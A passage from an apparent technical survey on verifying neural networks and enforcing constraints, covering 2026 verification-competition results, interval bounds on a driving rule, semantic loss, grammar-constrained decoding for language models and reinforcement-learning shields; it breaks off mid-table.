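Overall, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 problems, or 94 per cent. Almost a third of all the problems are from safeNLP, which uses two networks, each with a single hidden layer of 128 units. Without the safeNLP problems, the share solved is 91 per cent. The solved problems include 1,182 where the tool showed that the property is false.

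The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The tool proved all 18 properties of VGG16 but failed on 77 of the 200 problems about vision transformers, which are roughly 1,800 times smaller. Difficulty also depends on the kind of property, since some of the VGG16 problems allow only one pixel to change. For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the transformers, the people who proposed the benchmarks had removed images that a simple relaxation could certify. These percentages therefore measure progress on hard cases and provide little evidence of how robust the networks are on ordinary images.

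The traffic-sign benchmark is the closest to the driving rule. Its networks, whose weights are mostly +1 or −1, sort photographs into 43 kinds of German road sign. For 36 of the 45 problems, α,β-CROWN found a permitted change to the image that made the network misclassify the sign. No tool proved any of these networks robust around any of the chosen images.

The results of SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, show how much branch and bound contributes. SuperSimple looks for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without any splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 problems. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Some of the "proofs" in the competition are not rigorous, because SobolBox can report that a property holds on the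 basis of sampling and optimisation. Its developer describes these results as unsound.

Verification can't be fast on every network unless P equals NP, because a network can encode a Boolean satisfiability problem. One benchmark converts random formulas with v true-or-false variables and c clauses into networks with one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLU units. Each network can reach a certain output only if its formula has a solution. Four tools nevertheless solved all 100 of these problems, which had up to 100 variables each. The worst case limits what anyone can promise about a verifier, but it predicts poorly how the verifier will do on a given set of problems.

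The competition report's most informative results on ordinary robustness come from six networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained to be easy to certify. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, one network classified 83.5 per cent of the images correctly, and the tool certified 66.0 per cent as both correct and robust to changes of up to 2/255 in every colour value. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design reached 57.2 per cent accuracy and 35.5 per cent certified accuracy. Networks that tolerate larger changes classify fewer unaltered images correctly. Certification also takes a lot of computation. Of the 60,000 attempts, 2,994 ran out of time, and these alone took about 35 days of computing.

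### Carrying ranges through the driving rule

Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations*, found that existing techniques are partly sufficient for checking a system's neural and symbolic parts separately, but that some combined designs need adjusted or new methods. Manginas and colleagues adapt existing techniques to check both parts together. Their compiled rule is a circuit of simple arithmetic, so they can attach it to the networks' outputs as a few extra layers and run an ordinary network verifier on the combined system.

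Suppose a verifier has established that, for every permitted change to an image, the probability of "red light" lies between 0.5 and 0.7, that of "car in front" between 0.7 and 0.9, and that of "brake" between 0.6 and 0.8. The simplified circuit computes

p = (1 − car)(1 − red) × accelerate + brake

Interval arithmetic goes through this formula from left to right:

1. 1 − car lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and 1 − red between 0.3 and 0.5. Their product, the probability of a clear road, lies between 0.03 and 0.15.
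2. "Accelerate" lies between 0.2 and 0.4, so the first term lies between 0.006 and 0.06.
3. Adding "brake" gives a range for p of 0.606 to 0.86.

The lower limit combines the lowest value of "accelerate" with the lowest value of "brake", which can't occur together because the two always add up to 1. If we use accelerate = 1 − brake, the exact range is from 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.612 to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.83. Both calculations prove the property with a threshold of 0.5, but only the exact one proves it with a threshold of 0.61.

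In this case the loss is avoidable. The same probability can also be written as one minus the probability of accelerating when the road is not clear:

p = 1 − accelerate × (1 − (1 − car)(1 − red))

Interval arithmetic on this version gives 0.612 to 0.83 with no extra computation, because "brake" has disappeared and each remaining symbol appears only once. Intervals are exact when each symbol appears only once and the symbols can vary independently within their ranges. So two circuits for the same rule can lead to different verdicts on the same image. Larger rules usually can't be written with each symbol appearing once, so finding exact limits requires a search.

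If all symbols but one are fixed, p is a straight-line function of the remaining one, so its extremes lie at the ends of that symbol's range. The minimum and maximum of p over all symbols therefore occur where every symbol is at one of its two limits. Three independent symbols give 8 combinations of limits to check, and 30 give more than a billion.

For an uncompiled formula, each corner also requires its own weighted model count. This makes computing exact bounds NP^#P-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem an NP search could solve if each count took a single step. The hardness already appears in the special case where some symbols range from 0 to 1 and all the others are fixed at ½. At each corner, the ranging symbols are either true or false, and p is the share of truth assignments to the others that satisfy the formula. The maximum of p therefore exceeds ½ exactly when some choice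 for the ranging symbols makes the formula true for more than half of the assignments to the rest. Deciding whether such a choice exists is already known to be one of the hardest problems in the class.

Compiling the rule in advance makes each corner quick to evaluate, but it doesn't reduce the number of corners, and the search must be repeated over new ranges for every new image. Manginas and colleagues avoid this search by using intervals for the circuit as well as for the networks.

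Even the corner search doesn't give exact limits for the whole system. The lowest value, 0.612, occurs when "red light" is at 0.7, "car in front" at 0.9 and "brake" at 0.6. Perhaps no permitted image produces all three values at once, since the networks read the same pixels and the action selector may well brake more firmly as the red light becomes clearer. Separate ranges don't capture that connection. To capture it, a verifier would have to analyse the networks and the rule together, searching over the permitted images instead of the ranges.

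### How much the intervals lose on digit sums

Manginas and colleagues used sums of handwritten digits to measure how much they lose by relaxing the circuit. Each example consists of two to six images of single digits, and the system computes a probability for each possible total. In the previous chapter's sums, the digits formed two longer numbers. The network reads single digits with 98 per cent accuracy. They used each of the 10,000 test images once, which makes 5,000 two-digit examples but only 2,000 five-digit ones. They tried pixel changes of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01, and allowed 72 hours for each of the 15 combinations of digit count and pixel change.

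They compared two methods, both of which use intervals for the network. The end-to-end method exports network and circuit as a single file and continues with intervals to the final probability, using a verifier called auto_LiRPA. The hybrid method passes the network's output ranges to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, which searches for the exact extremes of the circuit. These are the results for pixel changes of up to 0.001:

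| Digits | Average limits, hybrid | Average limits, end-to-end | Certified, hybrid | Certified, end-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.871 to 0.981 | 0.871 to 0.982 | 90.60% | 90.60% |
| 3 | 0.815 to 0.972 | 0.815 to 0.974 | 86.17% | 86.11% |
| 4 | 0.764 to 0.962 | 0.763 to 0.965 | 81.33% | 81.21% |
| 5 | 0.731 to 0.928 | 0.716 to 0.958 | 78.31% | 76.67% |

Most of the decline from two digits to five comes from the network having more digits to read, not from the circuit. A sum is safe only if the network reads every digit in it safely. If the probability of reading one digit safely is 95.2 per cent, and digits are independent, the probability is 90.6 per cent for two digits and 78.2 per cent for five. These figures almost exactly match the hybrid column.

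Using intervals in the circuit accounts for the difference between the two methods' results, which is about 2 examples out of 3,333 with three digits, 3 out of 2,500 with four, and 33 out of 2,000 with five. The difference is small up to five digits, but it grew about tenfold between four digits and five. The methods can't be compared on six digits, because the hybrid method got through fewer than 5 per cent of those examples in 72 hours. With changes of up to 0.01, the hybrid method verified no examples with five or six digits, despite having far more processor threads available. The end-to-end method finished all 15 combinations.

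This is good evidence for relaxing the circuit, but weaker evidence of how close either method comes to the truth, because the hybrid method is exact only in its symbolic part. Both methods start from the same interval bounds on the network. If those bounds are too loose, both methods will fail to verify the same robust examples and will therefore agree perfectly.

Manginas and colleagues used Marabou as a fully exact reference. They ran it on the digit network alone because it doesn't support some of the full system's operations, including softmax, which turns a network's scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Marabou took an average of 314 seconds per image over 100 images, several orders of magnitude slower than the end-to-end method, which handled the complete system.

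However, stronger verifiers than Marabou are available for comparison. Marabou didn't enter the 2026 competition, where the best tools all used branch and bound with fast relaxations. The winner, α,β-CROWN, is built on auto_LiRPA, which Manginas and colleagues also used to compute their intervals. They list tighter bounds as future work, and a natural next step would be to try branch and bound on the combined system.

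The power grid benchmark suggests that a network and its reasoner could be verified together. In it, a network predicts settings for a grid, and a second stage uses squares, sines and cosines to calculate how badly those settings violate physical and operating limits. Ladner and colleagues explain that the designers built the second stage into the network because the specification format of the time could not express it. Manginas and colleagues do essentially the same with their circuit. α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the benchmark's 69 problems, as the table of competition results shows.

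### What the driving certificates cover

The driving experiment has a small circuit and much larger inputs. Each image has 240 × 320 pixels in three colours, or 230,400 input values, and passes through two networks with six layers each. The action selector was right on 96.3 per cent of the test images, slightly less often than the object detector. The end-to-end method gave these results:

| Largest permitted change per value | Images certified | Time per image |
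|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% | 0.091 s |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% | 0.092 s |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% | 0.091 s |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% | 0.092 s |
| 0.001 | 0.00% | 0.092 s |

The time stays constant because interval propagation performs the same operations however wide the ranges are. For the same reason, extra time can't make a failed proof succeed, as it could with branch and bound.

Manginas and colleagues omitted the hybrid method's results because they were nearly identical, which they attribute to the circuit's small size. The formula for p suggests a further reason. If "brake" and "accelerate" have separate ranges, every symbol in the simplified circuit appears only once, so intervals and an exact corner search must give the same limits. Almost all of the looseness therefore comes from the networks. The drop from 82.64 to 6.21 per cent occurs because the ranges widen from layer to layer, and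 the final zero doesn't mean that any image is actually vulnerable.

The largest permitted change, 0.001, is extremely small. A normal digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. If the networks receive these values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, one step is about 0.004, so the largest change is about a quarter of a step. The paper doesn't specify the scaling, but with the other common choices a step would be even larger compared with 0.001. The stored frame is therefore the only ordinary digital image within the permitted range, and a single run of the networks would have been enough to check it. The proof also covers the values between steps, which can arise when software resizes an image or rounds differently on another machine. It doesn't cover dirt on the lens, a change in the light or visible camera noise.

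The same caution applies to the digit sums, since their table also uses changes of up to 0.001. Only the largest setting, 0.01, allows a change of one or two full steps.

Much larger neighbourhoods are possible in principle. Kaulen certified his first CIFAR-10 network on 66 per cent of its images at 2/255, a change nearly 800 times the 0.00001 at which the driving system reached 96.82 per cent. But his images were only 32 × 32 pixels, he used a stronger verifier, and he trained the network with certification in mind. Manginas and colleagues used standard training and expect certified training to let their method handle substantially larger changes. Nobody has yet shown how much it would help with full dashcam images, or how much accuracy the detector would lose.

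### Stating other kinds of property

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that a verified property of a model gives practical assurance only if it is connected to the requirements of the system around it. A threshold on the rule's probability fits those requirements poorly, because a car usually takes the action with the higher score. A more direct requirement would be that, for every image in the set, if the detector's output for "red light" exceeds 0.5, the action selector scores "brake" above "accelerate".

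Several research groups have developed languages for requirements of this kind. Manginas and colleagues discuss three earlier approaches. Michael Akintunde and colleagues (2020) verify groups of agents that perceive through a neural network and choose actions by explicit rules. Xuan Xie, Kristian Kersting and Daniel Neider (2022) verify statements about one or more networks. Matthew Daggitt and colleagues (2024) developed Vehicle, a tool for programs that contain both networks and ordinary code. More recently, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) present the toolbox NNV3 as a common framework for verifying many types of network.

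| Approach | How the user states a property | What does the checking |
|---|---|---|
| Akintunde and colleagues | A temporal logic about what agents can bring about over time | Mixed-integer optimisation, using Gurobi |
| Xie, Kersting and Neider | Conditions on the inputs and outputs of networks, in the style of Hoare logic ("if this holds before, that holds after") | Marabou |
| Vehicle | A functional programming language, also usable for training | Marabou |
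| Manginas and colleagues | A logical formula and a threshold for its probability | Interval propagation in auto_LiRPA |
| NNV3 | The competition's VNN-LIB format, plus fairness and changes to weights | Sets of possible outputs, computed exactly or approximately, or sampling |

The languages in the first three rows can express requirements about what a system does, but they have no general way of reasoning about probabilities. They also depend on complete solvers. Marabou took 314 seconds on a single handwritten digit, so it seems unlikely to handle two six-layer networks and 230,400 inputs. The method of Manginas and colleagues is faster and supports probabilistic reasoning, but it can certify only thresholds on the probability of a formula.

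Fast verifiers are beginning to support more expressive specification languages. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, allows a single specification to refer to several networks, which the older version did not. Four benchmarks in the competition's second track exist only in this format, and α,β-CROWN solved all 200 of their problems, 80 with a proof and 120 with a counterexample. In principle, a user could now write the requirement about the detector and the action selector in VNN-LIB and check it with a branch-and-bound verifier, without a probability threshold.

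NNV3 also uses VNN-LIB but has a different way of representing ranges. Its basic object is the star set, which contains all points of the form

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, with Pα ≤ q

Here c is a central point, each vᵢ is a direction in which x can move, and the inequalities limit how far. Because several quantities can share the same α, a star set can preserve the connections between them that intervals lose. In the driving example, brake = 0.7 + 0.1α and accelerate = 0.3 − 0.1α, with α between −1 and 1, describe the same ranges as before but always sum to 1. Star sets pass through linear layers without loss. ReLU units require splitting or an approximation, and the multiplications in the driving circuit would also need an approximation. In the 2026 competition, the NNV tool came fifth, solving 1,991 of the 3,373 problems (59 per cent).

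The strength of NNV3 is the range of properties it covers, including robustness to small changes in a network's weights. Most certificates assume, without saying so, that the deployed network has exactly the weights the verifier analysed. But developers often store weights at lower precision to save memory, which changes each one slightly. Tumlin and colleagues tested the effect of such changes on a network that recognises handwritten digits, varying all the weights in one layer at a time. When the weights in one of the layers varied by 0.2 per cent of that layer's weight range, about the rounding error of 8-bit storage, NNV3 certified 69 out of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. Varying several layers together, or wide layers, takes much more computation, and NNV3 doesn't yet model the integer arithmetic that networks compressed in this way often use.

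For networks too large for exact analysis, NNV3 can switch to a mode that runs the network on samples and returns a probabilistic guarantee. The user writes the same specification in both modes, so a report that a property "passed" has to state which mode was used.

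## Constraints built into a model's output

A verifier examines a network after training and may fail to prove that it obeys a required rule. Developers can also build the rule into the system, either as a training penalty, which only encourages compliance, or in the output layer, which enforces it.

### Penalties during training

The semantic loss, which Jingyi Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, penalises a network for giving probability to outputs that break a rule. It is the negative logarithm of the weighted model count:

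L(φ, p) = −log WMC(φ)

Training minimises the ordinary loss plus λ times this penalty, where the developer chooses the weight λ. For the dashcam image on which the driving rule holds with probability 0.724, the penalty is 0.32. Raising "brake" from 0.7 to 0.95 reduces it to 0.05. But with "brake" still at 0.7, the penalty also falls to 0.06 if the object detector lowers both "red light" and "car in front" to 0.1. Since both more braking and poorer detection reduce the penalty, labelled images are needed to discourage poorer detection.

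Each evaluation needs a weighted model count, which usually requires a compiled circuit. Logic Tensor Networks avoid the counting by using fuzzy logic, where each connective is a simple formula on degrees of truth. A common formula for "a or b" is a + b − ab. Evaluating a rule this way takes time proportional to its length, but the result is not a probability. If "brake" has a truth degree of 0.7, "brake or brake" gets 0.91, although the two are logically equivalent.

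A low penalty gives a guarantee only for the training images. If the semantic loss averages 0.05 on those images, the average probability of satisfying the rule on them is at least e^−0.05, or about 95 per cent.

Similarly, an instruction in a language model's prompt makes compliance more likely but does not enforce it. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) measured how often small language models (fewer than 3 billion parameters) followed a schema, which is a formal description of the fields an output must contain. Without enforcement, 38.5 per cent of the outputs broke the schema.

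### Output layers that exclude violations

A semantic probabilistic layer, a design published by Kareem Ahmed and colleagues in 2022, multiplies the network's distribution by the constraint and rescales the result:

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(y) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y q(y | x) · c(y)

Here q is the network's distribution over outputs y for an input x, and c(y) is 1 if y satisfies the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. Both q and c are circuits. If they split up the symbols in compatible ways, a program can multiply them efficiently and compute Z in a single pass. q doesn't have to treat the symbols as independent. Compiling the constraint takes the most computation.

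In the driving example, when the action is treated as a single choice, Z is again 0.724. The layer divides the probability of each permitted combination by this number, so "brake" rises from 0.7 to 0.967. Unlike the certificates in the previous chapter, this guarantee covers every input, so no image can produce a forbidden combination.

It still concerns only the four symbols, and enforcement changes the probabilities of all of them. The probability of a red light falls from 0.6 to 0.58 because the layer discards cases in which the car accelerates at a red light. A driving rule describes how a car should behave, so it shouldn't change the estimate of whether the light is red, as a rule about how the world is could. A designer would do better to leave the detector's output alone and constrain only the action given what the detector reports. The probability of "brake" is then 0.92 + 0.08 ×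 0.7 = 0.976.

Training with the layer in place also changes what the network learns. The loss for a correct label y is −log q(y | x) + log Z(x), where Z(x) is the total probability the network gives to permitted outputs, so the loss depends only on the ratio of q(y | x) to Z(x). This loss doesn't penalize the network for giving probability to forbidden outputs, so developers can't expect it to obey the rule if they later remove the layer.

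For outputs that are numbers, Mihaela Stoian, Eleonora Giunchiglia and their co-authors have built layers that repair a network's output until it satisfies a set of linear inequalities. They developed them for networks that generate synthetic tables of data. Suppose instead that a network plans a speed v in metres per second and a following distance g in metres, and must satisfy g ≥ 2v, g ≤ 40 and v ≥ 0. It proposes v = 25 and g = 35. The layer works in two stages:

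1. Before training, it fixes an order for the variables, say v and then g, and works out what the inequalities imply for v alone. Since 2v ≤ g ≤ 40, v can be at most 20.
2. For each output, it moves each variable in turn to the nearest value its limits allow. Here v becomes 20. Then g must lie between 40 and 40, so it becomes 40.

Without the first stage, the layer would have kept v = 25 and found no permitted value for g. The order of the variables matters, because starting with g gives v = 17.5 and g = 35. Neither order gives the permitted point closest to the proposal, which is v = 19 and g = 38. With many variables, the first stage can produce a very large number of inequalities, but it has to run only once.

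Moving values to the nearest limit makes outputs pile up on the boundary of the permitted region. In 2025, Leander Kurscheidt and colleagues published a layer for algebraic constraints that instead renormalises, as the semantic probabilistic layer does, but with an integral in place of the sum. This keeps a proper probability distribution over the permitted region, which can be defined by linear inequalities combined with AND and OR. The integral is the computationally demanding part, since even computing the volume of a region bounded by linear inequalities is #P-hard.

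### Masking tokens in a language model

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The possible outputs are far too many for a circuit that covers whole texts, so grammar-constrained decoding applies the rule at each step:

1. A parser reads the text so far and records where it stands in the grammar. A lexer keeps track of any word that is still incomplete.
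2. For every token in the vocabulary, the program checks whether adding it would leave a text that could still be completed correctly. The result is a mask of permitted tokens.
3. The program sets the probability of every other token to zero and divides the rest by their sum.
4. It draws a token, updates the parser and repeats until it draws the end marker, which the mask permits only when the text is complete.

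Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, give an example from a small language for operations on bits. After "(bv", the parser has not yet received a complete operator, but the lexer has narrowed the options to "bvand", "bvlshr" and "bvor". It therefore permits a token that starts with "a", "l" or "o" and blocks "x".

Constraining a model's output to a simple format adds little running time. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured two models of about 8 billion parameters on vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Enforcing a schema for JSON, a standard data format, slowed them by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27, or 0.4 to 1.9 milliseconds per token. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) likewise describes the running time its method adds as generally negligible.

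Constraining output to a programming language is harder. *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026) tested XGrammar2, a leading grammar engine, on Bython, a version of Python with braces. With 16 texts in a batch, none of the three models had finished after 24 hours, because the batch has to wait for the text that takes longest to mask. The paper's method, CFGZIP, compresses the set of tokens to check and makes batched decoding two to eight times faster for C++.

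The relative slowdown also depends on the model. *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (2025) had models fill gaps in existing code. Constraints increased the median time per token by 320 per cent for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, but by 20 per cent for one with 33 billion, which takes longer per token even without constraints.

### Enforcing types and equivalence

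The context-free grammars usually used to constrain output can require balanced brackets but not that a program declares a variable before using it. Type-constrained decoding adds such conditions. This is difficult because an unfinished program may look wrong but still become valid as more is written. In TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript, "1 + myString" might fail where a number is required, but "1 + myString.length" is fine. In 2025, Niels Mündler and colleagues published a decoder that works directly on TypeScript text and checks whether an unfinished program can still be made valid.

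*ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is a general framework in which the user writes conditions on a program's structure instead of its text. In its introductory example, the model must write a sum of odd numbers with an even total. Suppose the model has written "1+2". ChopChop builds a finite description of all the programs that could begin this way. It then applies the user's pruning functions, which remove programs that break the conditions, and checks whether any remain. ChopChop blocks a second "+" because that would fix 2, an even number, as one of the numbers in the sum. It allows another "2" because the text could continue to "1+221".

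The guarantee has two parts. ChopChop checks each finished program before returning it, so every returned program satisfies the condition if that final check is sound. If the check on unfinished programs never rejects one that could be completed, common sampling methods can still produce every valid program that the unconstrained model could. For TypeScript, no check can be exact. Nagy and colleagues use one that keeps every well-typed program but also lets through some unfinished programs that cannot be completed. This is the same trade as a verifier's relaxation, except that the imprecision slows generation instead of preventing a proof.

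They tested three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, each at five levels of randomness. One set of tasks was to rewrite a short program as an equivalent one, and the other was to write TypeScript that compiles. These are the success rates over all runs:

| Decoding method | Equivalent program (150 runs) | TypeScript that compiles (1,080 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 17% | 72% |
| Grammar only | 26% | 60% |
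| ChopChop | 83% | 86% |
| Mündler and colleagues' tool | Not applicable | 96% |

Grammar-only decoding did worse than unconstrained decoding on TypeScript because the grammar covers only part of the language and excludes some programs that would compile. Mündler and colleagues' tool covers more of the language, which explains most of its lead. The TypeScript figures don't measure whether the programs solve the task.

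ChopChop's failures were mainly runs that reached the 150-second limit or the token limit. In one program, a model declared a constant and later generated code to change it. The type rules prevented the change, but by then the program followed an approach that couldn't work. In such cases, a model may produce blank space, comments or ever more deeply nested arithmetic until time runs out.

The constraints added 64 to 204 milliseconds per token for TypeScript and 49 to 564 for equivalence. Nagy and colleagues consider this overhead very small, but type checking more than doubled the time per token for the largest model, which needs about 81 milliseconds without constraints. They describe their implementation as relatively unoptimised and expect large improvements.

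### How masking distorts probabilities

Masking guarantees that the output is valid, but it doesn't preserve the relative probabilities of the valid outputs. Suppose a model receives a dashcam frame and outputs two tokens, an action followed by the state of the traffic light. It assigns "accelerate" a probability of 0.6 and "red" a probability of 0.9 regardless of the action. A rule forbids the output "accelerate, red".

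| Output | Original model | Original model, given the rule | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate, clear | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Accelerate, red | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Brake, clear | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Brake, red | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.36 |

The third column divides the permitted probabilities by their sum, 0.46, as a semantic probabilistic layer would. Masking permits "accelerate" as the first token because a valid continuation exists. It then blocks "red", so the model writes "clear" even though it assigns "red" nine times the probability. Every masked output obeys the rule, and in most of them the car accelerates. The order of fields in a schema can matter as much as the rule. If the format put the light before the action, masking would give "red, brake" a probability of 0.9.

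To correct the first step, the program would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model will finish the text validly from there. This chance is 0.1 after "accelerate" and 1 after "brake", so 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.06 and 0.4, which are in the right proportion. For real texts, the calculation has to cover every possible continuation, and *GrammarRL* (2026) calls it generally impractical.

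*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) measures how far masking moves the output from the original model. Each step adds −log α to this distance, where α is the total probability of the permitted tokens, so the distance is large when a model that would otherwise write "The answer is 14" has to begin with a brace. Some of this distance is unavoidable, since any method that enforces the rule must exclude forbidden outputs. In the traffic-light example, the minimum is −log 0.46, or 0.78, and masking averages 1.38.

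Rejection sampling gives exactly the right distribution. The model generates text without constraints, and the program discards invalid texts until it gets a valid one. The example needs 2.2 attempts on average, but a model that rarely produces a valid text may need thousands. A method called ASAp records which beginnings led to dead ends and gradually reduces their probability in later samples. Özgü and colleagues propose SHIM, a correction that needs less computation. It trains a small model to predict the chance of a valid ending from the parser state, the lexer state and the next token. Fitting this model uses 1,000 unconstrained texts per grammar and takes at most five minutes.

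They compared the methods on 14 small grammars. The table shows averages. Distortion is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's own distribution over valid outputs, so zero means a perfect match.

| Method | Distortion | Time per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 s |
| ASAp, up to 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 s |
| SHIM, small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 s |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 s |

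ASAp improves as it collects samples, so the limit of 100 samples puts it at a disadvantage, but its running time explains the limit. On a full grammar for SQL, the standard database language, it took about 84 minutes to produce one output. SHIM only reweights tokens that the mask already permits, so outputs stay valid, but its remaining error has no bound, and on one of four SQL queries it did worse than plain masking. *GrammarRL* trains the language model with the mask applied and rewards good complete outputs. This moves the extra computation to training and no longer tries to preserve the model's original distribution.

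### Do constraints harm reasoning?

Several studies have found that models solve fewer problems when they have to answer in a fixed format. Researchers disagree about whether this is caused by asking for the format or by enforcing it.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, attribute the loss of accuracy mainly to asking for a format rather than enforcing it. They gave six open-weight models problems in mathematics, science and logic, and asked for answers in four formats. Asking for a format reduced accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it with the same prompt reduced accuracy by a further 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 showed it without enforcement. Three newer commercial models lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format without enforcement.

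Verma reached the opposite conclusion using 200 grade-school maths problems. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −3.4 and +5.7 points. Enforcing JSON lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The two studies' results agree more than their conclusions do. Both tested Qwen3-8B and found that enforcing JSON lowered its maths accuracy compared with only asking for it. On Lee and colleagues' harder problems, asking for JSON lowered accuracy by 9.1 points and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 6.5. In Verma's test, however, asking for JSON improved this model's accuracy. Verma's conclusion about enforcement also rests heavily on one model, Llama. Measurement mistakes can easily produce effects of this size. Verma's first run showed a 27-point loss because the model's reasoning mode was left on and answers hit the token limit before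 they were complete. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

The evidence that constraints cause harm is strongest for small models that must answer without reasoning first. In Ray's main test, enforcing an answer-only schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5 to 100 per cent but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7 to 11.0 per cent. The share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5 to 88.9 per cent.

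*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) explains why an answer-only format can hurt. If the grammar permits only "yes" or "no", the model must compute the answer in a single step, and a model with a fixed number of layers can solve only a limited class of problems that way. Deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links is believed to lie outside this class. With enough intermediate steps, a suitable model can carry out any polynomial-time computation. The proof of the limitation covers only formats with finitely many possible answers, so it doesn't apply to a schema with a free-text field for reasoning.

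Their remedy, CRANE, enforces the grammar only from the point where the model produces an opening marker such as "<<" until the closing ">>". The model writes freely everywhere else. On maths problems with symbolic answers, CRANE beat the best alternative by 2 to 10 percentage points on all nine models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, answered 38 per cent correctly with CRANE, compared with 29 per cent both under full constraints and when it reasoned without any.

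CRANE's result is good evidence against the claim that constraints in themselves harm reasoning, because it got more answers right than free reasoning with about the same number of tokens (159 against 155 for that model). Constraining the whole output took only 27 tokens and produced a higher share of valid expressions (99 per cent, against 94 per cent for CRANE). CRANE's constraint applies only once the model writes the opening marker, which a model that reasons freely may never do.

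### Valid form and unfinished output

Constrained decoding guarantees that, for any prompt, a finished output satisfies the encoded constraint, provided that the grammar and the masking program are correct. The output may still be false or useless. Nagy and colleagues found that a model had written "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program", and the grammar had accepted the sentence as a series of function calls.

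Function calling, where a model's output triggers an action by another program, shows the difference between valid and correct output. Verma enforced a schema on models that had to choose a function and its arguments. The share of correct calls didn't change for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose calls were already valid. For Qwen3-8B, validity rose from 84.5 to 100 per cent and correctness from 52.0 to 57.5 per cent. Catching a well-formed call to the wrong function requires a check on meaning after generation. To prevent a harmful sequence of permitted calls, a system needs a shield that tracks actions over time.

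The guarantee covers only finished text. A mask ensures that a text can be completed, but the model may reach its token limit first. *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* reports that constrained models fell short of 100 per cent syntactic correctness in most of its tests. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes models, more often smaller ones, that repeat themselves endlessly without breaking the rules. Ordinary answers can also be too long. When Verma let Qwen3-8B answer maths questions without a format constraint, 59.2 per cent of its answers hit a limit of 256 tokens, and 0.2 per cent hit a limit of 1,024.

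A JSON object without its closing brace causes an error in the program that reads it, but some unfinished outputs are valid. If a model is writing the database command "DELETE FROM logs WHERE year < 2020" and stops after "logs", the shortened command deletes every entry. The receiving program therefore has to check that generation ended with the end marker, and a published validity rate should count the runs that ended without it.

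## Shields that block unsafe actions

A shield blocks or replaces an action after which the system could no longer be sure of staying safe. The output layers and masks of the previous chapter check one output at a time, which isn't enough for an agent whose actions have delayed effects. For example, a car driving too fast and too close to a stationary vehicle will hit it even if it brakes at every later step.

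Researchers mostly develop shields for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues describe a design that many later shields build on:

1. Write the safety rule in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "at the next step", and translate it into an automaton. This is a simple machine that follows events and enters an error state when an event breaks the rule.
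2. Describe the environment with another automaton, called the abstraction. It lists what could happen after each action, without probabilities, and leaves out everything that has no bearing on the rule.
3. Combine the two into a game, in which each state pairs a state of the rule with a state of the environment. The environment picks what happens next and the agent picks an action. The agent loses if the rule's automaton reaches its error state.
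4. Find the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does.
5. At each step, permit only actions that are certain to lead to another state in this region.

Their running example is a water tank that must never overflow or run dry, and whose valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. With G for "always" and X for "at the next step", part of the rule is

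G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)

The tank holds 100 litres, and up to 2 litres can flow in per second. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank contains more than 93 litres, because the valve would then have to stay open for three seconds. The game used to compute this shield has 602 states.

### Finding the safe states

A simplified driving example shows how to find the winning region. The state consists of a car's speed, from 0 to 3, and the number of free cells between it and the car in front. Braking lowers the speed by one and accelerating raises it by one, within these limits. The car then moves forward a number of cells equal to its new speed. At each step, the car in front either stays where it is or moves one cell forward.

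The algorithm starts with every state in which the cars have not collided. It first removes the states from which both actions could cause an immediate collision. These are speed 2 with no free cells and speed 3 with zero or one free cell. It then removes any state from which both actions could lead to a collision or a removed state. The only one is speed 3 with two free cells, because braking leads to speed 2 with no free cells. Another round removes nothing, so the remaining states are the winning region.

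| Speed | Free cells needed to be in the winning region | Free cells needed before the shield permits "accelerate" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
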